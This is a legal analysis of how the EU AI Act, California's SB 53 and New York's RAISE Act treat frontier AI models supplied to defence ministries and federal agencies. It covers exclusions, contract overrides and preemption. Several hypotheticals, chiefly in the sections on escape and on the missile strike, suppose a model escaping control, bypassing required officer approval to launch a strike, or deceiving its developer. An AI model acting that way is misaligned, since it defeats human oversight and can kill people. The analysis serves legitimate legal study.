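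The ministry's use belongs in the developer's risk assessment because Article 55 covers risks from use generally. The Code defines use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", according to Pistillo. But the developer has to assess only the systemic risks from that use, which the Act limits to those that stem from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. Theft of the weights from the ministry's network could qualify, as could an agent with broad permissions escaping control, but a mistaken summary in one intelligence report normally would not.

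A supporter of the competence reading could accept that the model is covered and still object to questions about what the ministry does with it. The two readings may still lead to similar assessments here, because the developer knows which permissions and safeguards it supplied and can assess the likely risks from those without learning about particular operations.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes its public model on military documents, makes it refuse fewer requests, and supplies this version only to a defence ministry. The European Commission treats later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The defence version is therefore not a new model, and the developer can't avoid its duties by renaming it and supplying it to only one customer. Signatories to the Code must also describe the versions of a model that are in use and how their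 safeguards differ, which would include the lower refusal rate.

The developer can argue that a heavily altered defence version is a separate model, because under Recital 97 modification or fine-tuning can turn existing models into new ones. The guidelines apply that passage mainly to changes made by other companies, but a court might accept the argument. That would reopen the dispute about defence-only models, but would not automatically free the developer from its EU duties.

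The answer changes if the ministry or its contractor does the fine-tuning independently. Under the guidelines, whoever modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25, far more than fine-tuning on a collection of reports is likely to need. The original developer stays responsible for the original model. The Commission considers that a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the systemic risk, which implies that the Commission may expect the developer to foresee some effects of smaller ones.

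The hardest case is a model trained from scratch for the ministry, where the result could depend on who owns the model, even if the work is the same. If a company owns the model and sells the ministry a copy, the company has placed it on the market, and on the textual reading all the usual duties apply. If the ministry commissions the model, owns it from the start and never supplies it to anyone, the ministry looks more like the provider.

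The company could also argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, since a model with one customer on a closed network can't spread far. But the Commission might regard the closed network as a safeguard, and it will not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk category. The company would do better to argue that limited distribution is one of the model's "specific characteristics", the ground the Act provides, although the guidelines do not address that argument.

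**A model never placed on the EU market and used by a US agency.** If an American company supplies a model to an American agency for use in the United States, the company has not placed it on the EU market. The Act therefore requires no framework or risk assessment for the model, whether or not the national-security exclusion applies. Sending the model's output to Europe could bring the agency's system under the Act, but the rule on output refers only to AI systems, so supplying the model still wouldn't count as placing it on the EU market.

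Moving the system to Europe could change the answer. Suppose a contractor builds the model into an intelligence tool and supplies it to American forces at a base in Germany. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the EU market once someone puts a system containing it into service there. The model's developer becomes its provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, in which case the contractor becomes the model's provider. The exclusion may cover the tool, but on the textual reading it doesn't cover the model inside. The guidelines don't discuss foreign forces, and a court might well hesitate to apply them so literally.

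The case is also narrower than it appears, because many American developers sell their models in Europe. If a company fine-tunes one of those models for a US agency, the agency's version is, under the Commission's broad definition, part of a model already on the EU market. The company would then have to consider the American deployment in its EU risk assessment, but only for risks that could reach the EU, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing the weights and using them against European power grids.

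## Reading the exclusion for lawful federal activity in California and New York

Neither California's nor New York's law exempts a model because a government uses it. Both laws therefore still apply to a model above the compute threshold when an American developer supplies it only to a US federal agency, though the EU may require nothing of the developer in that case. The "Exceptions" section of New York's act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), lists only universities doing academic AI research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

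Both states instead define catastrophic risk to exclude "a foreseeable and material risk from" information that is publicly available elsewhere, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, or "lawful activity of the federal government". The federal-activity exclusion is worded identically in section 22757.11(c)(2)(B) of SB 53 and section 1420(3)(b)(ii) of RAISE, and neither act defines any of its words.

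### The effect on a developer's framework

Both acts define a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a risk falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, the developer doesn't have to set a threshold for it, test for it or reduce it.

A developer can leave out less than the exclusion suggests, because the developer's thresholds concern what a model can do, regardless of the customer. Anthropic's framework for SB 53 covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Suppose a developer sells the same model to the public and to the Air Force. It has to find out whether the model can help a criminal make nerve gas, and the answer also applies to the Air Force's copy.

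The exclusion matters more when the government gets its own version of a model. Suppose tests show that a model gives expert help with dangerous pathogens, so the developer adds filters before releasing it. A federal biodefence laboratory needs that help for vaccine research and gets a version without the filters. The developer can leave the laboratory's lawful research out of its assessment. But its framework still has to address the risk that a thief copies the unfiltered version or a scientist uses it to poison people, because neither is lawful federal activity. It could do this by limiting who can log in, for example.

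A developer can still cover excluded federal uses in its framework, though an attorney general may find that promise as hard to enforce as one about models below the compute threshold. The definition also affects which incidents a developer must report, and California's whistleblower chapter repeats it, including the exclusion.

### Who decides what is lawful

Neither act names anyone to decide whether a federal activity is lawful. The developer has to judge first, because it assesses a model before deploying it. The developer will usually know less than the agency about the planned use, and will probably rely on the agency's assurance. That assurance may rest on a legal opinion that the developer's staff aren't cleared to read.

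An attorney general who disagreed could sue for a penalty, and a judge might then have to decide whether a military operation was legal. American courts often avoid such decisions. The word "lawful" may therefore restrain developers less than it appears to, at least for secret operations.

The definition concerns foreseeable risks, so it makes sense to judge lawfulness at the time the developer makes its assessment. Suppose an agency says it will use a model for authorised cyber operations against foreign military networks, and the developer has no reason to doubt this. A later court ruling that one operation was illegal wouldn't by itself show that the assessment was deficient. But if an official watchdog had already reported that the agency was using an earlier version illegally, the assessment should have covered the risk of further illegal use, because that risk was foreseeable and the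 exclusion applies only to lawful activity.

Unlawful federal activity isn't automatically a catastrophic risk, because it must also meet the rest of the definition. If an agency used a model to read millions of people's emails without a warrant, but nobody died and no property was damaged, the state acts wouldn't require the developer to assess that risk.

The acts also don't specify which law the activity must comply with. An operation can be fully authorised under American law and still violate a treaty. A developer would argue that domestic authorisation is enough, and a state court would find that test easier to apply than the laws of war. State law is a less plausible standard, because federal officers carrying out authorised duties are largely immune from state prosecution.

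### Whether an accident or escape counts as federal activity

If a model escapes an agency's control while the agency is using it lawfully, a court's reading of "activity of" determines whether the developer had to assess that risk.

On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only harm the government lawfully intends, such as the destruction its weapons are built to cause. On a broad reading, it covers any risk that arises while the government is lawfully using the model, including accidents and escapes.

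| Risk during federal use | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons laboratory designs nuclear warheads with the model | Excluded | Excluded |
| The military authorises the model to carry out a cyberattack on its own | Excluded | Excluded |
| That cyberattack spreads to civilian hospitals | Unclear | Excluded |
| The model escapes the agency's control | Developer must assess it | Excluded |
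| Foreign spies steal the weights from the agency's network | Developer must assess it | Unclear |
| An employee uses the model for a private crime | Developer must assess it | Developer must assess it |

There is a reasonable case for the broad reading. Running a model is a lawful federal activity, and a model can escape from an agency only if the agency has run it. The exclusion doesn't contain the word "intended" or an equivalent. Legislators may also have wanted to keep the states out of federal operations, but the narrow reading would require companies to assess, under state law, what could go wrong inside the Pentagon. A developer facing a fine could point out that courts sometimes resolve unclear penalty provisions in the defendant's favour.

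The narrow reading still fits the text better. The exclusion covers risk "from" lawful activity, and an escape results at least as much from how the model behaves and how its developer trained it as from the agency's decision to use it. The definition also includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and a federal agency is a user. That wording isn't conclusive, because on the broad reading it would still apply to private users.

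The two neighbouring exclusions both concern harm that the model doesn't really cause, either because the information was available anyway or because the model didn't materially contribute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), connects the definition to a recommendation by the governor's expert working group that lawmakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what earlier technology already posed. The narrow reading fits this pattern because the government is responsible for the deaths if it decides to bomb a target, whereas an escaped model is itself the source of the added danger.

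The exclusion would still matter on the narrow reading, although a supporter of the broad reading might argue that it would be redundant because the definition already leaves out most intended military harm. The definition covers expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon, however closely humans supervise the work, so without the exclusion a developer might have to assess a federal laboratory's warhead designs as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion would also matter for cyberattacks that the military authorises a model to carry out without human oversight.

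The cyberattack that spreads to hospitals is a hard case under the narrow reading, because the government intended the attack but not its spread. A court could treat the whole operation as federal activity, much as it would treat a bomb that missed its target. Or it could ask whether the model did something its operators had not authorised. If it did, the case would be more like an escape.

### State, local and foreign governments

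The exclusion covers only federal activity, so a developer that supplies a state agency, a city police force or a foreign ministry has to assess the risks as it would for a private customer.

Only a small difference may separate a covered use from an excluded one. For example, when California's governor calls out a National Guard unit to deal with a riot, its members serve the state. If the president then takes the unit into federal service, the same people are doing federal work, and their planning software, though unchanged, could come within the exclusion.

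The exclusion doesn't cover allied governments either. American and British weapons laboratories both design nuclear warheads lawfully. If both used the same frontier model, the developer could leave the American work out of its assessment but would have to consider whether the British work posed a catastrophic risk. It is hard to see a safety reason for that difference. More likely, legislators were thinking about the limits on a state's power over the federal government, which are irrelevant to the British government.

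Contractors are a harder case because the state acts lack the EU provision's wording, which applies the exclusion regardless of the type of entity doing the work. If a defence firm runs a model for an agency under the agency's direction, a court could well treat the work as federal activity. The firm's own research, or a sale to another country, would not qualify.

It would be too broad a reading to treat fine-tuning a model for an agency as federal activity, though a developer might claim this, since developers are often federal contractors. The definition covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If a federal contract turned all of those into federal activity, the exclusion would exempt government deployments after all.

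### Human oversight and the example of a missile strike

Much military use falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk even without the exclusion. For cyberattacks and violent crimes, the definition requires the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Meaningful human involvement of any of these kinds takes the conduct outside this part of the definition, but neither act specifies how much involvement is "meaningful". An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour provides some oversight, but a court might decide that it isn't meaningful.

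Suppose an Air Force unit uses a frontier model to plan a missile strike. The model proposes a target and a time, officers check the plan and give the order, and the strike kills 60 people. The model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths, but the missile carried ordinary explosives, humans supervised the strike, and the model did not evade anyone's control. The definition therefore doesn't cover this kind of harm, and the developer had no duty to assess the risk of it. This result doesn't depend on the exclusion and would be the same for a foreign air force.

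Now suppose the officers asked only for a list of possible targets, but the model had access to the command system, bypassed the required officer approval, and launched the same strike. The model has evaded its user's control, so the exclusion now matters. On the narrow reading, the strike was not federal activity because nobody in the government decided to carry it out. If the risk was foreseeable and material, the developer should have assessed it before supplying the model, perhaps by testing whether the model bypasses approval steps to finish a military task. On the broad reading, the risk came from the unit's lawful use of a planning tool, so the developer could leave it out of its assessment.

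The developer would probably run a similar test in either case. A model that bypasses an officer's approval might also bypass a bank manager's, and the developer has to assess the risk of escape for its commercial customers. The broad reading would mainly remove the duty to consider how the Air Force's version differs, such as in its access to weapons.

The result changes again if the Air Force authorises the model to launch strikes without asking anyone. The model then acts without oversight but does not evade control. The definition covers such violence only where it would be murder or assault if a human committed it, and a lawful wartime strike is neither. An unlawful strike might be murder, but then the exclusion for *lawful* activity would not apply. The exclusion therefore makes almost no difference to authorised killing with conventional weapons.

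Cyberattacks are different because the definition covers them whether or not they would be crimes. If the military authorises a model to act on its own to shut down an enemy's power grid, and the damage could exceed $1 billion, only the exclusion frees the developer from having to assess that risk.

### How the exclusion entered California's law

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had no such exclusion. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists three exclusions from "critical harm", the bill's main term, and none is for federal activity. The bill dealt with federal use only through an early version of the contract-conflict clause. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee reprinted, Newsom disagreed with the view that California had no role in regulating the technology's "potential national security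 implications".

SB 53 also began without the exclusion. The same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a version that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and listed no exclusions from catastrophic risk. That version covered crimes that a model committed with "limited human intervention". It also covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight, so it would have covered an AI assistant that helped a human military hacker.

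By 5 September 2025, when the Assembly amended the bill on the floor, legislators had added the exclusion and replaced the older oversight wording with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The new wording probably took more military use out of the law than the exclusion did, because it removed nearly all cyber operations in which a human stays in charge.

The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the exclusion among 13 sets of changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This somewhat supports the broad reading, since a court should assume that a concession was meant to have a real effect. But the analysis doesn't specify how large the concession was, and even on the narrow reading the exclusion relieves developers of some work.

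It also doesn't identify who asked for the exclusion. The committee printed a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The letter's national-security concern is that foreign adversaries might obtain the confidential risk summaries that companies send to the state. The committee also printed Anthropic's letter of support, which praises the exemptions for smaller companies and doesn't mention federal activity.

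The committee's hearing on 11 September also gives a court little evidence, beyond the text itself, of what the legislature intended by the exclusion. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, went through the main amendments without mentioning the exclusion, and no member asked about it. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The committee then approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

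In California, a general instruction in section 5(b) of SB 53 favours the narrow reading. It requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which according to the findings include alerting policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced AI. Courts that read a protective law liberally tend to read its exceptions narrowly. But the instruction shouldn't carry too much weight, because SB 1047 contained the same sentence, which suggests routine drafting, and a court can't use it to ignore an exclusion that the legislature included.

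### How New York came to have the same words

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had no exclusion for federal activity. Like SB 1047, it used the term "critical harm", which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The Air Force strike in the example would not have met the threshold for harm, since it killed 60 people.

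Under that version, harm inflicted by another person counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. If a president ordered a nuclear strike with a warhead that a model had helped design, the developer could have argued that none of its safety protocols would have prevented the order. But it would have had to make that argument case by case. Because the June version still prohibited deployments that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a developer that lost the argument might have been barred from supplying the laboratory at all.

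The March 2026 rewrite dropped this rule and brought in California's definition, including the exclusion. New York most likely adopted the exclusion as part of the definition, without making a separate decision about federal agencies.

The sponsors' public statements don't suggest otherwise. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores present the law as protecting the public from large technology companies that put profit first. Law firm commentary adds little. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists lawful federal activity among the risks that California excludes, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) does the same for New York, but neither interprets the exclusion.

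Wiley's summary also wrongly says that a model's evasion of control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The act applies that condition to incidents in which a model deceives its developer, not to the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer relying on the summary might assess fewer escape scenarios than New York requires, for both federal and private customers.

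Most of the arguments for the narrow reading also apply in New York, but RAISE, unlike SB 53, has no instruction to construe it liberally. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could settle the question, however, because section 1429 allows it to adopt rules implementing the act. A rule could state whether developers must assess the risk of a model escaping from a federal agency, provided it did not contradict the definition. California gives no agency a comparable power, and its Department of Technology's yearly recommendations need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

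## When a federal contract or federal law overrides the state duties

A federal contract can override a developer's duty under California's SB 53 even when a risk meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Under section 5(d), the contract-conflict clause, the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The clause isn't limited to national security, so it covers contracts with the Department of Agriculture as well as those with the Pentagon.

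New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, so a developer there has to rely on the US Constitution, which protects federal contractors less than they might expect.

### What counts as a strict conflict

SB 53 doesn't define "strictly conflicts". The phrase most naturally means that the developer can't obey both the act and the contract. A state duty that only makes the contract slower or more expensive to perform wouldn't be a strict conflict under that reading.

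A developer can often meet both the state duties and the federal requirement by redacting what it publishes. The text that AGORA reproduces allows redactions to protect national security or to comply with federal or state law, but it doesn't mention contracts. Suppose a Department of Agriculture contract keeps test results for a crop-disease model confidential for purely administrative reasons. The redaction provision probably wouldn't cover those results, so the developer would need to rely on section 5(d).

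"To the extent" means that only the conflicting part of a duty lapses. If the contract forbids publishing test results for the government's version of a model, the developer can leave them out of its transparency report. It must still run the tests its framework requires, publish the rest of the report and meet all its duties for its other models. If the secrecy requirement expires after two years, the conflict ends then.

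The act doesn't require a developer to tell the state it is relying on section 5(d), or to show anyone the contract. The attorney general might first learn of the conflict from the developer's defence to a lawsuit. The clause also covers contracts signed after the act took effect, so an agency and a company can agree to a term that removes a state duty.

The agency will often have more bargaining power in that negotiation. In early March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for safeguards on military uses of its technology, according to RANE's *California Executive Order Requires Companies With State Contracts to Issue AI Safeguards* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. later backed the company's removal from the department's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.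 After that, a developer may hesitate to insist on contract language preserving its reports to California. Some developers may also welcome the secrecy, and the state would have trouble telling which side had asked for it.

### The effect on employees who report dangers

Section 5(d) applies to "this act", which includes SB 53's whistleblower chapter. That chapter bars developers from making contracts that prevent certain safety staff from reporting dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers who can deal with the problem.

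Suppose a Pentagon contract requires a developer to stop its staff from discussing the model's failures with anyone outside the project. The whistleblower chapter prohibits the developer from accepting that term, but under section 5(d) the contract overrides the prohibition. A court might refuse to let a developer benefit from a term it was prohibited from accepting. The wording favors the developer, though, because the legislature could have limited section 5(d) to the chapter on frameworks and didn't.

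Employees would keep some protection. A developer's promise to keep staff quiet doesn't require it to fire an engineer who speaks up anyway, so the ban on retaliation doesn't strictly conflict with that promise. Section 5(d) also doesn't affect California's older general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which is not part of SB 53.

### The narrower version in SB 1047

SB 1047, which California vetoed in 2024, contained a narrower version of the clause. The enrolled text (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) also said "strictly conflict", but the clause applied only to "products or services" and could override only the section containing developers' safety duties. The whistleblower protections were in another section, so the clause would not have let a federal contract override them.

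SB 1047 also kept the safety duties in force for any use not covered by a federal contract, even if a federal body had already used or trained the same model. SB 53 has no equivalent sentence. Suppose a developer sells one model to both the public and the Air Force, and the Air Force contract makes the results of their joint tests confidential. Under SB 1047, the developer would clearly have kept its duties for the public release. Under SB 53, it could argue that publishing those results in any document would breach the contract. The better answer is that the developer can run its own tests and publish those results instead, which removes the strict conflict.

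### Supply through a cloud firm or integrator

Many agencies buy AI through a cloud firm, or through an integrator that assembles products from several suppliers. Section 5(d) doesn't cover the developer's agreement with that intermediary, even if it repeats the agency's secrecy terms word for word.

Federal purchasing rules make such repetition likely. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, has been writing a standard clause for large language models in 2026. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), made the main contractor responsible for the compliance of any "Service Provider", meaning a company that supplies or operates the AI without being a party to the contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains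 that the June draft required contractors to pass its terms down the whole supply chain, including to developers outside the main contract.

The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must pass the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer whose model runs entirely on a cloud firm's servers, and which never sees the agency's prompts, may therefore receive no federal terms, and so none that could conflict with SB 53.

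If the developer does receive a secrecy term from the cloud firm, it is worse off than a developer that agreed to the same secrecy directly with the agency, because only the direct contractor can use section 5(d). The indirect supplier could argue that its term really comes from the federal contract, but the clause requires a contract *between* the agency and a frontier developer, and a court would find it hard to ignore that word.

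The same problem could arise when a developer sells to the government through a subsidiary. A sales subsidiary normally hasn't trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer, and SB 53 doesn't treat an affiliate's contracts as the developer's own. A careful company would have the parent developer sign the contract too.

The cloud firm may itself train frontier models. Its contract with the agency would then literally be between a federal body and "a frontier developer", even though the firm didn't develop the model it is reselling. That probably doesn't help the model's developer, because one company's duty to report to California doesn't conflict with another company's promise of confidentiality.

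### What a developer in New York can argue

The New York State Senate's print of the amended RAISE Act has no express clause on federal preemption either. It doesn't need one, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law override conflicting state law with or without such a clause. For the same reason, section 5(e) of SB 53, under which the act yields to federal preemption, adds little.

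Section 5(d) of SB 53 goes beyond federal preemption, because a contract is not ordinarily a federal law. It lets a developer in California rely on the contract alone, while a developer in New York has to show that federal law supports the contract term or that the Constitution protects the developer as a federal contractor.

In *Within Bounds*, Rubenstein (2026) identifies three limits on state power over federal contractors: preemption, intergovernmental immunity and the contractor defences. He concludes that states keep broad authority within these limits.

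Congress can preempt state law expressly or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. It has done neither for frontier safety frameworks. A developer would more likely argue that RAISE conflicts with a particular federal law, either because obeying both is impossible or because the state duty obstructs Congress's goals. A federal ban on disclosing classified information is the clearest example of the first kind of conflict.

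In the leading case on contractors, *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), Arkansas had convicted a builder of working on an Air Force base without a state licence. Federal procurement rules already required the agency to judge whether a bidder was responsible, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not use licensing to judge this again.

One part of RAISE resembles a licence. Section 1428 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the supervising office's costs. But the statement covers details such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office doesn't decide whether the company is fit to build AI. The filing duty would therefore probably survive a challenge based on *Leslie Miller*. The developer would have a much better case if New York tried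 to stop a delivery to an air base because of a missing form.

Under the doctrine of **intergovernmental immunity**, states may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or those who deal with it. The doctrine dates to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. Contractors rarely benefit from the ban on direct regulation, because a federal contract doesn't normally make a company an arm of the government. In *Nwauzor v. GEO Group* (2025), for example, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Washington State apply its minimum wage to detainees working in a privately run federal immigration facility.

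In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court let Ohio apply an extra workers' compensation award to an employee of a federal nuclear contractor because a federal law permitted it. No federal law gives New York similar permission to regulate AI suppliers, so the case is less useful to New York than it first appears.

The ban on discrimination is stricter. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law that applied special rules only to people working for the federal government at one nuclear site. RAISE doesn't single out federal suppliers in this way. If anything, it treats them better, since it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

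A developer might still object to RAISE's exemptions for academic research at New York universities and for the Empire AI consortium. In *Davis v. Michigan* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a tax that exempted state and local pensions but not federal ones, and it refused to consider the state's reasons. The comparison probably fails for an ordinary company selling models to the Pentagon, because such a company isn't very similar to a university research consortium. The comparison would be closer for a private contractor that ran a federal laboratory in New York and trained a frontier model there for research.

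Two recent appeals decisions went further in protecting contractors. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit struck down California's ban on private immigration detention because it would have removed a whole category of detention capacity that federal authorities used. The ban applied to for-profit facilities operating under "a contract or agreement with a governmental entity", according to an opinion published by Midpage. In *CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), the Third Circuit rejected a similar ban, partly because the federal government was the only buyer in that market and partly because the court thought New Jersey meant to obstruct the federal government. Rubenstein criticises the inquiry into motive because he finds no support for it in the Supreme Court's cases.

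Neither decision binds the federal courts in New York, which are in a different circuit. Neither applies well to RAISE, because the act bans no sales and the government is one of many buyers of frontier models. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been easier to challenge, because it prohibited some deployments and so could have stopped a federal purchase.

**Contractor defences.** In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a military supplier from a state-law claim over a helicopter's design. The protection applies when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about but the government didn't. A developer could use similar reasoning if an agency had specifically ordered it not to file a report, but its argument would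 be much weaker if the agency had simply bought the model and never mentioned reporting.

Together, these doctrines protect a developer whose contract reflects a requirement of federal law, but they give little help to one that agreed to confidentiality because a contracting officer preferred it. In New York, that second developer may have to choose between breaching its contract and breaking state law, so it should ask for a confidentiality exception that covers disclosures required by state law.

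### Federal action against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules. The order also made states' eligibility for some federal funding programmes depend on complying with the federal policy, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement*. In March 2026 the White House followed with a plan urging states not to regulate, according to RANE.

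None of this relieves a developer of its duties under SB 53 or RAISE. An executive order generally can't displace a state statute by itself; Congress has to do it, or an agency has to act under powers Congress gave it. The disclosure standard is the part of the order most relevant to these duties, but the commission would first have to show that its authority over communications covers AI developers' safety documents. The funding condition might push the state to change its law, but it gives a developer no defence in the meantime.

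New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. On 17 November 2026, its attorney general announced a new unit to lead enforcement, according to a notice published alongside Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

On 30 March 2026 Newsom also ordered that AI companies seeking California state contracts have safety guardrails. Rubenstein points out that intergovernmental immunity doesn't apply when states regulate their own institutions. Section 5(d) doesn't limit such conditions either, because it restricts only SB 53.

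Under Section 5(d), a federal agency can still override a developer's SB 53 duties through a direct contract, without relying on the executive order, Congress or a court ruling on preemption. The contract could, for example, require the developer to withhold a report from California.

### Testing three contract terms

The table covers cases where no federal law independently forbids the disclosure. The reseller column covers cases where the reseller has also passed the same term on to the developer.

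| Term | SB 53, direct contract | SB 53, through a reseller | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure of anything about the government version | Overrides duties that the developer can't meet without breaching it | Duties remain | Duties remain |
| Use for any lawful purpose | Duties remain, though the framework may need changing | Duties remain | Duties remain |
| Nothing on safety reporting | Duties remain | Duties remain | Duties remain |

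GSA's March draft, since replaced, had a non-disclosure clause that required a contractor to treat custom models and all associated data as "the Government's confidential information". If a developer fine-tuned a frontier model for an agency under that clause, and the result was different enough to need its own transparency report, the report would have to include the model's release date and intended uses. The agency could regard both as confidential, and the developer could rely on section 5(d) to omit them. The developer could still give its own website and contact details, which disclose nothing about the model.

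Incident reports are less likely to conflict. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, and it exempts the report from public-records requests. A developer could often write that description without including the agency's prompts or documents. A confidential report would conflict with a contract that forbids telling any third party that an incident occurred, but not with one that forbids only public disclosure.

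The definitions in the final GSA clause could make this harder. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Even a short report that an agency's model had deceived its developer during a cyber operation might reveal such information. Whether the report strictly conflicted with the contract would depend on what the contract allowed the developer to do with those records.

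Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. Applying that exception to SB 53 is circular, because the contract allows only disclosures that the law requires, and SB 53 requires none that would strictly conflict with a federal contract. A sensible way to resolve this is to read the contract first. If it permits legally required disclosures, the developer can report without breaching it, so there is no strict conflict and the state duty applies.

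The General Services Administration (GSA) drafted an AI contract clause in March that would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon had reportedly demanded similar terms from Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In June GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, as Crowell & Moring explain.

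Such a term affects the state duties less than its breadth suggests, because neither state act limits how customers use a model. A customer's right to use the model also doesn't prevent the developer from testing it, publishing a framework or reporting an incident.

The difficulty comes from the developer's own framework, which the developer can change if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose the developer promises in its framework that every deployed model will refuse detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, and a federal biodefence laboratory's contract forbids those refusals. State law requires the developer to follow its framework, so it appears unable to comply with both the law and the contract while that promise stands. It could instead promise to limit the unfiltered version to vetted laboratory staff, and then comply with both. Publishing the change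 would also show the public that some customers get a model with fewer refusals.

To keep its original promise, a developer might argue that its safeguards are not "discretionary policies", because state law requires it to follow them. The agency could reply that the developer chose them. The agency's argument is stronger, since neither state required those particular safeguards.

A federal contract that doesn't mention safety reporting can't strictly conflict with SB 53, so SB 53 applies in full. In New York, the developer can't claim that the government directed it not to report. The same is true of a contract that requires reports only to the federal agency. For example, Will reports that GSA's final clause gives a contractor seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. A developer can send that notice and still report a critical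 safety incident to the state. Both state acts add their duties to those under other laws, so a report to the federal government doesn't by itself satisfy either act.

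## What a developer must publish about a model supplied to a government

Unless a federal contract or law displaces the state duties, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and transparency reports. The framework covers all its frontier models, including any that only an agency uses. Each transparency report covers a single model, and the developer must put it on its website by the time it deploys that model. Whether a government version needs its own report depends on what "deploy" and "substantially modified" mean in the state acts.

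The framework describes general methods, so it rarely requires the developer to reveal a secret. However, it must explain how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering, and neither act defines "unreleased". The most natural reading is that weights on an agency's classified network are still unreleased, since the public can't download them. On that reading, the developer should explain how it protects those copies, for example by setting security conditions before delivery. A developer might argue that it released the weights when it gave them to the agency.

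### Whether supplying an agency counts as deployment

Under both state acts, a developer deploys a model even if only one third party gets access to it, and an agency would normally count as a third party. In New York, a developer would have only a weak argument to the contrary, based on the act's definition of "person", which leaves out government bodies. The act uses "third party" here instead, the same term it uses for outside evaluators, and in practice those include government bodies. Anthropic, for example, lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations that have tested its models.

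The exception for access given primarily for "developing or evaluating" the model is broader. If an agency's analysts spend three months scoring a model's answers to questions about old reports, the developer doesn't need to publish anything yet. Once the analysts start relying on the answers in their daily work, evaluation is probably no longer the primary purpose.

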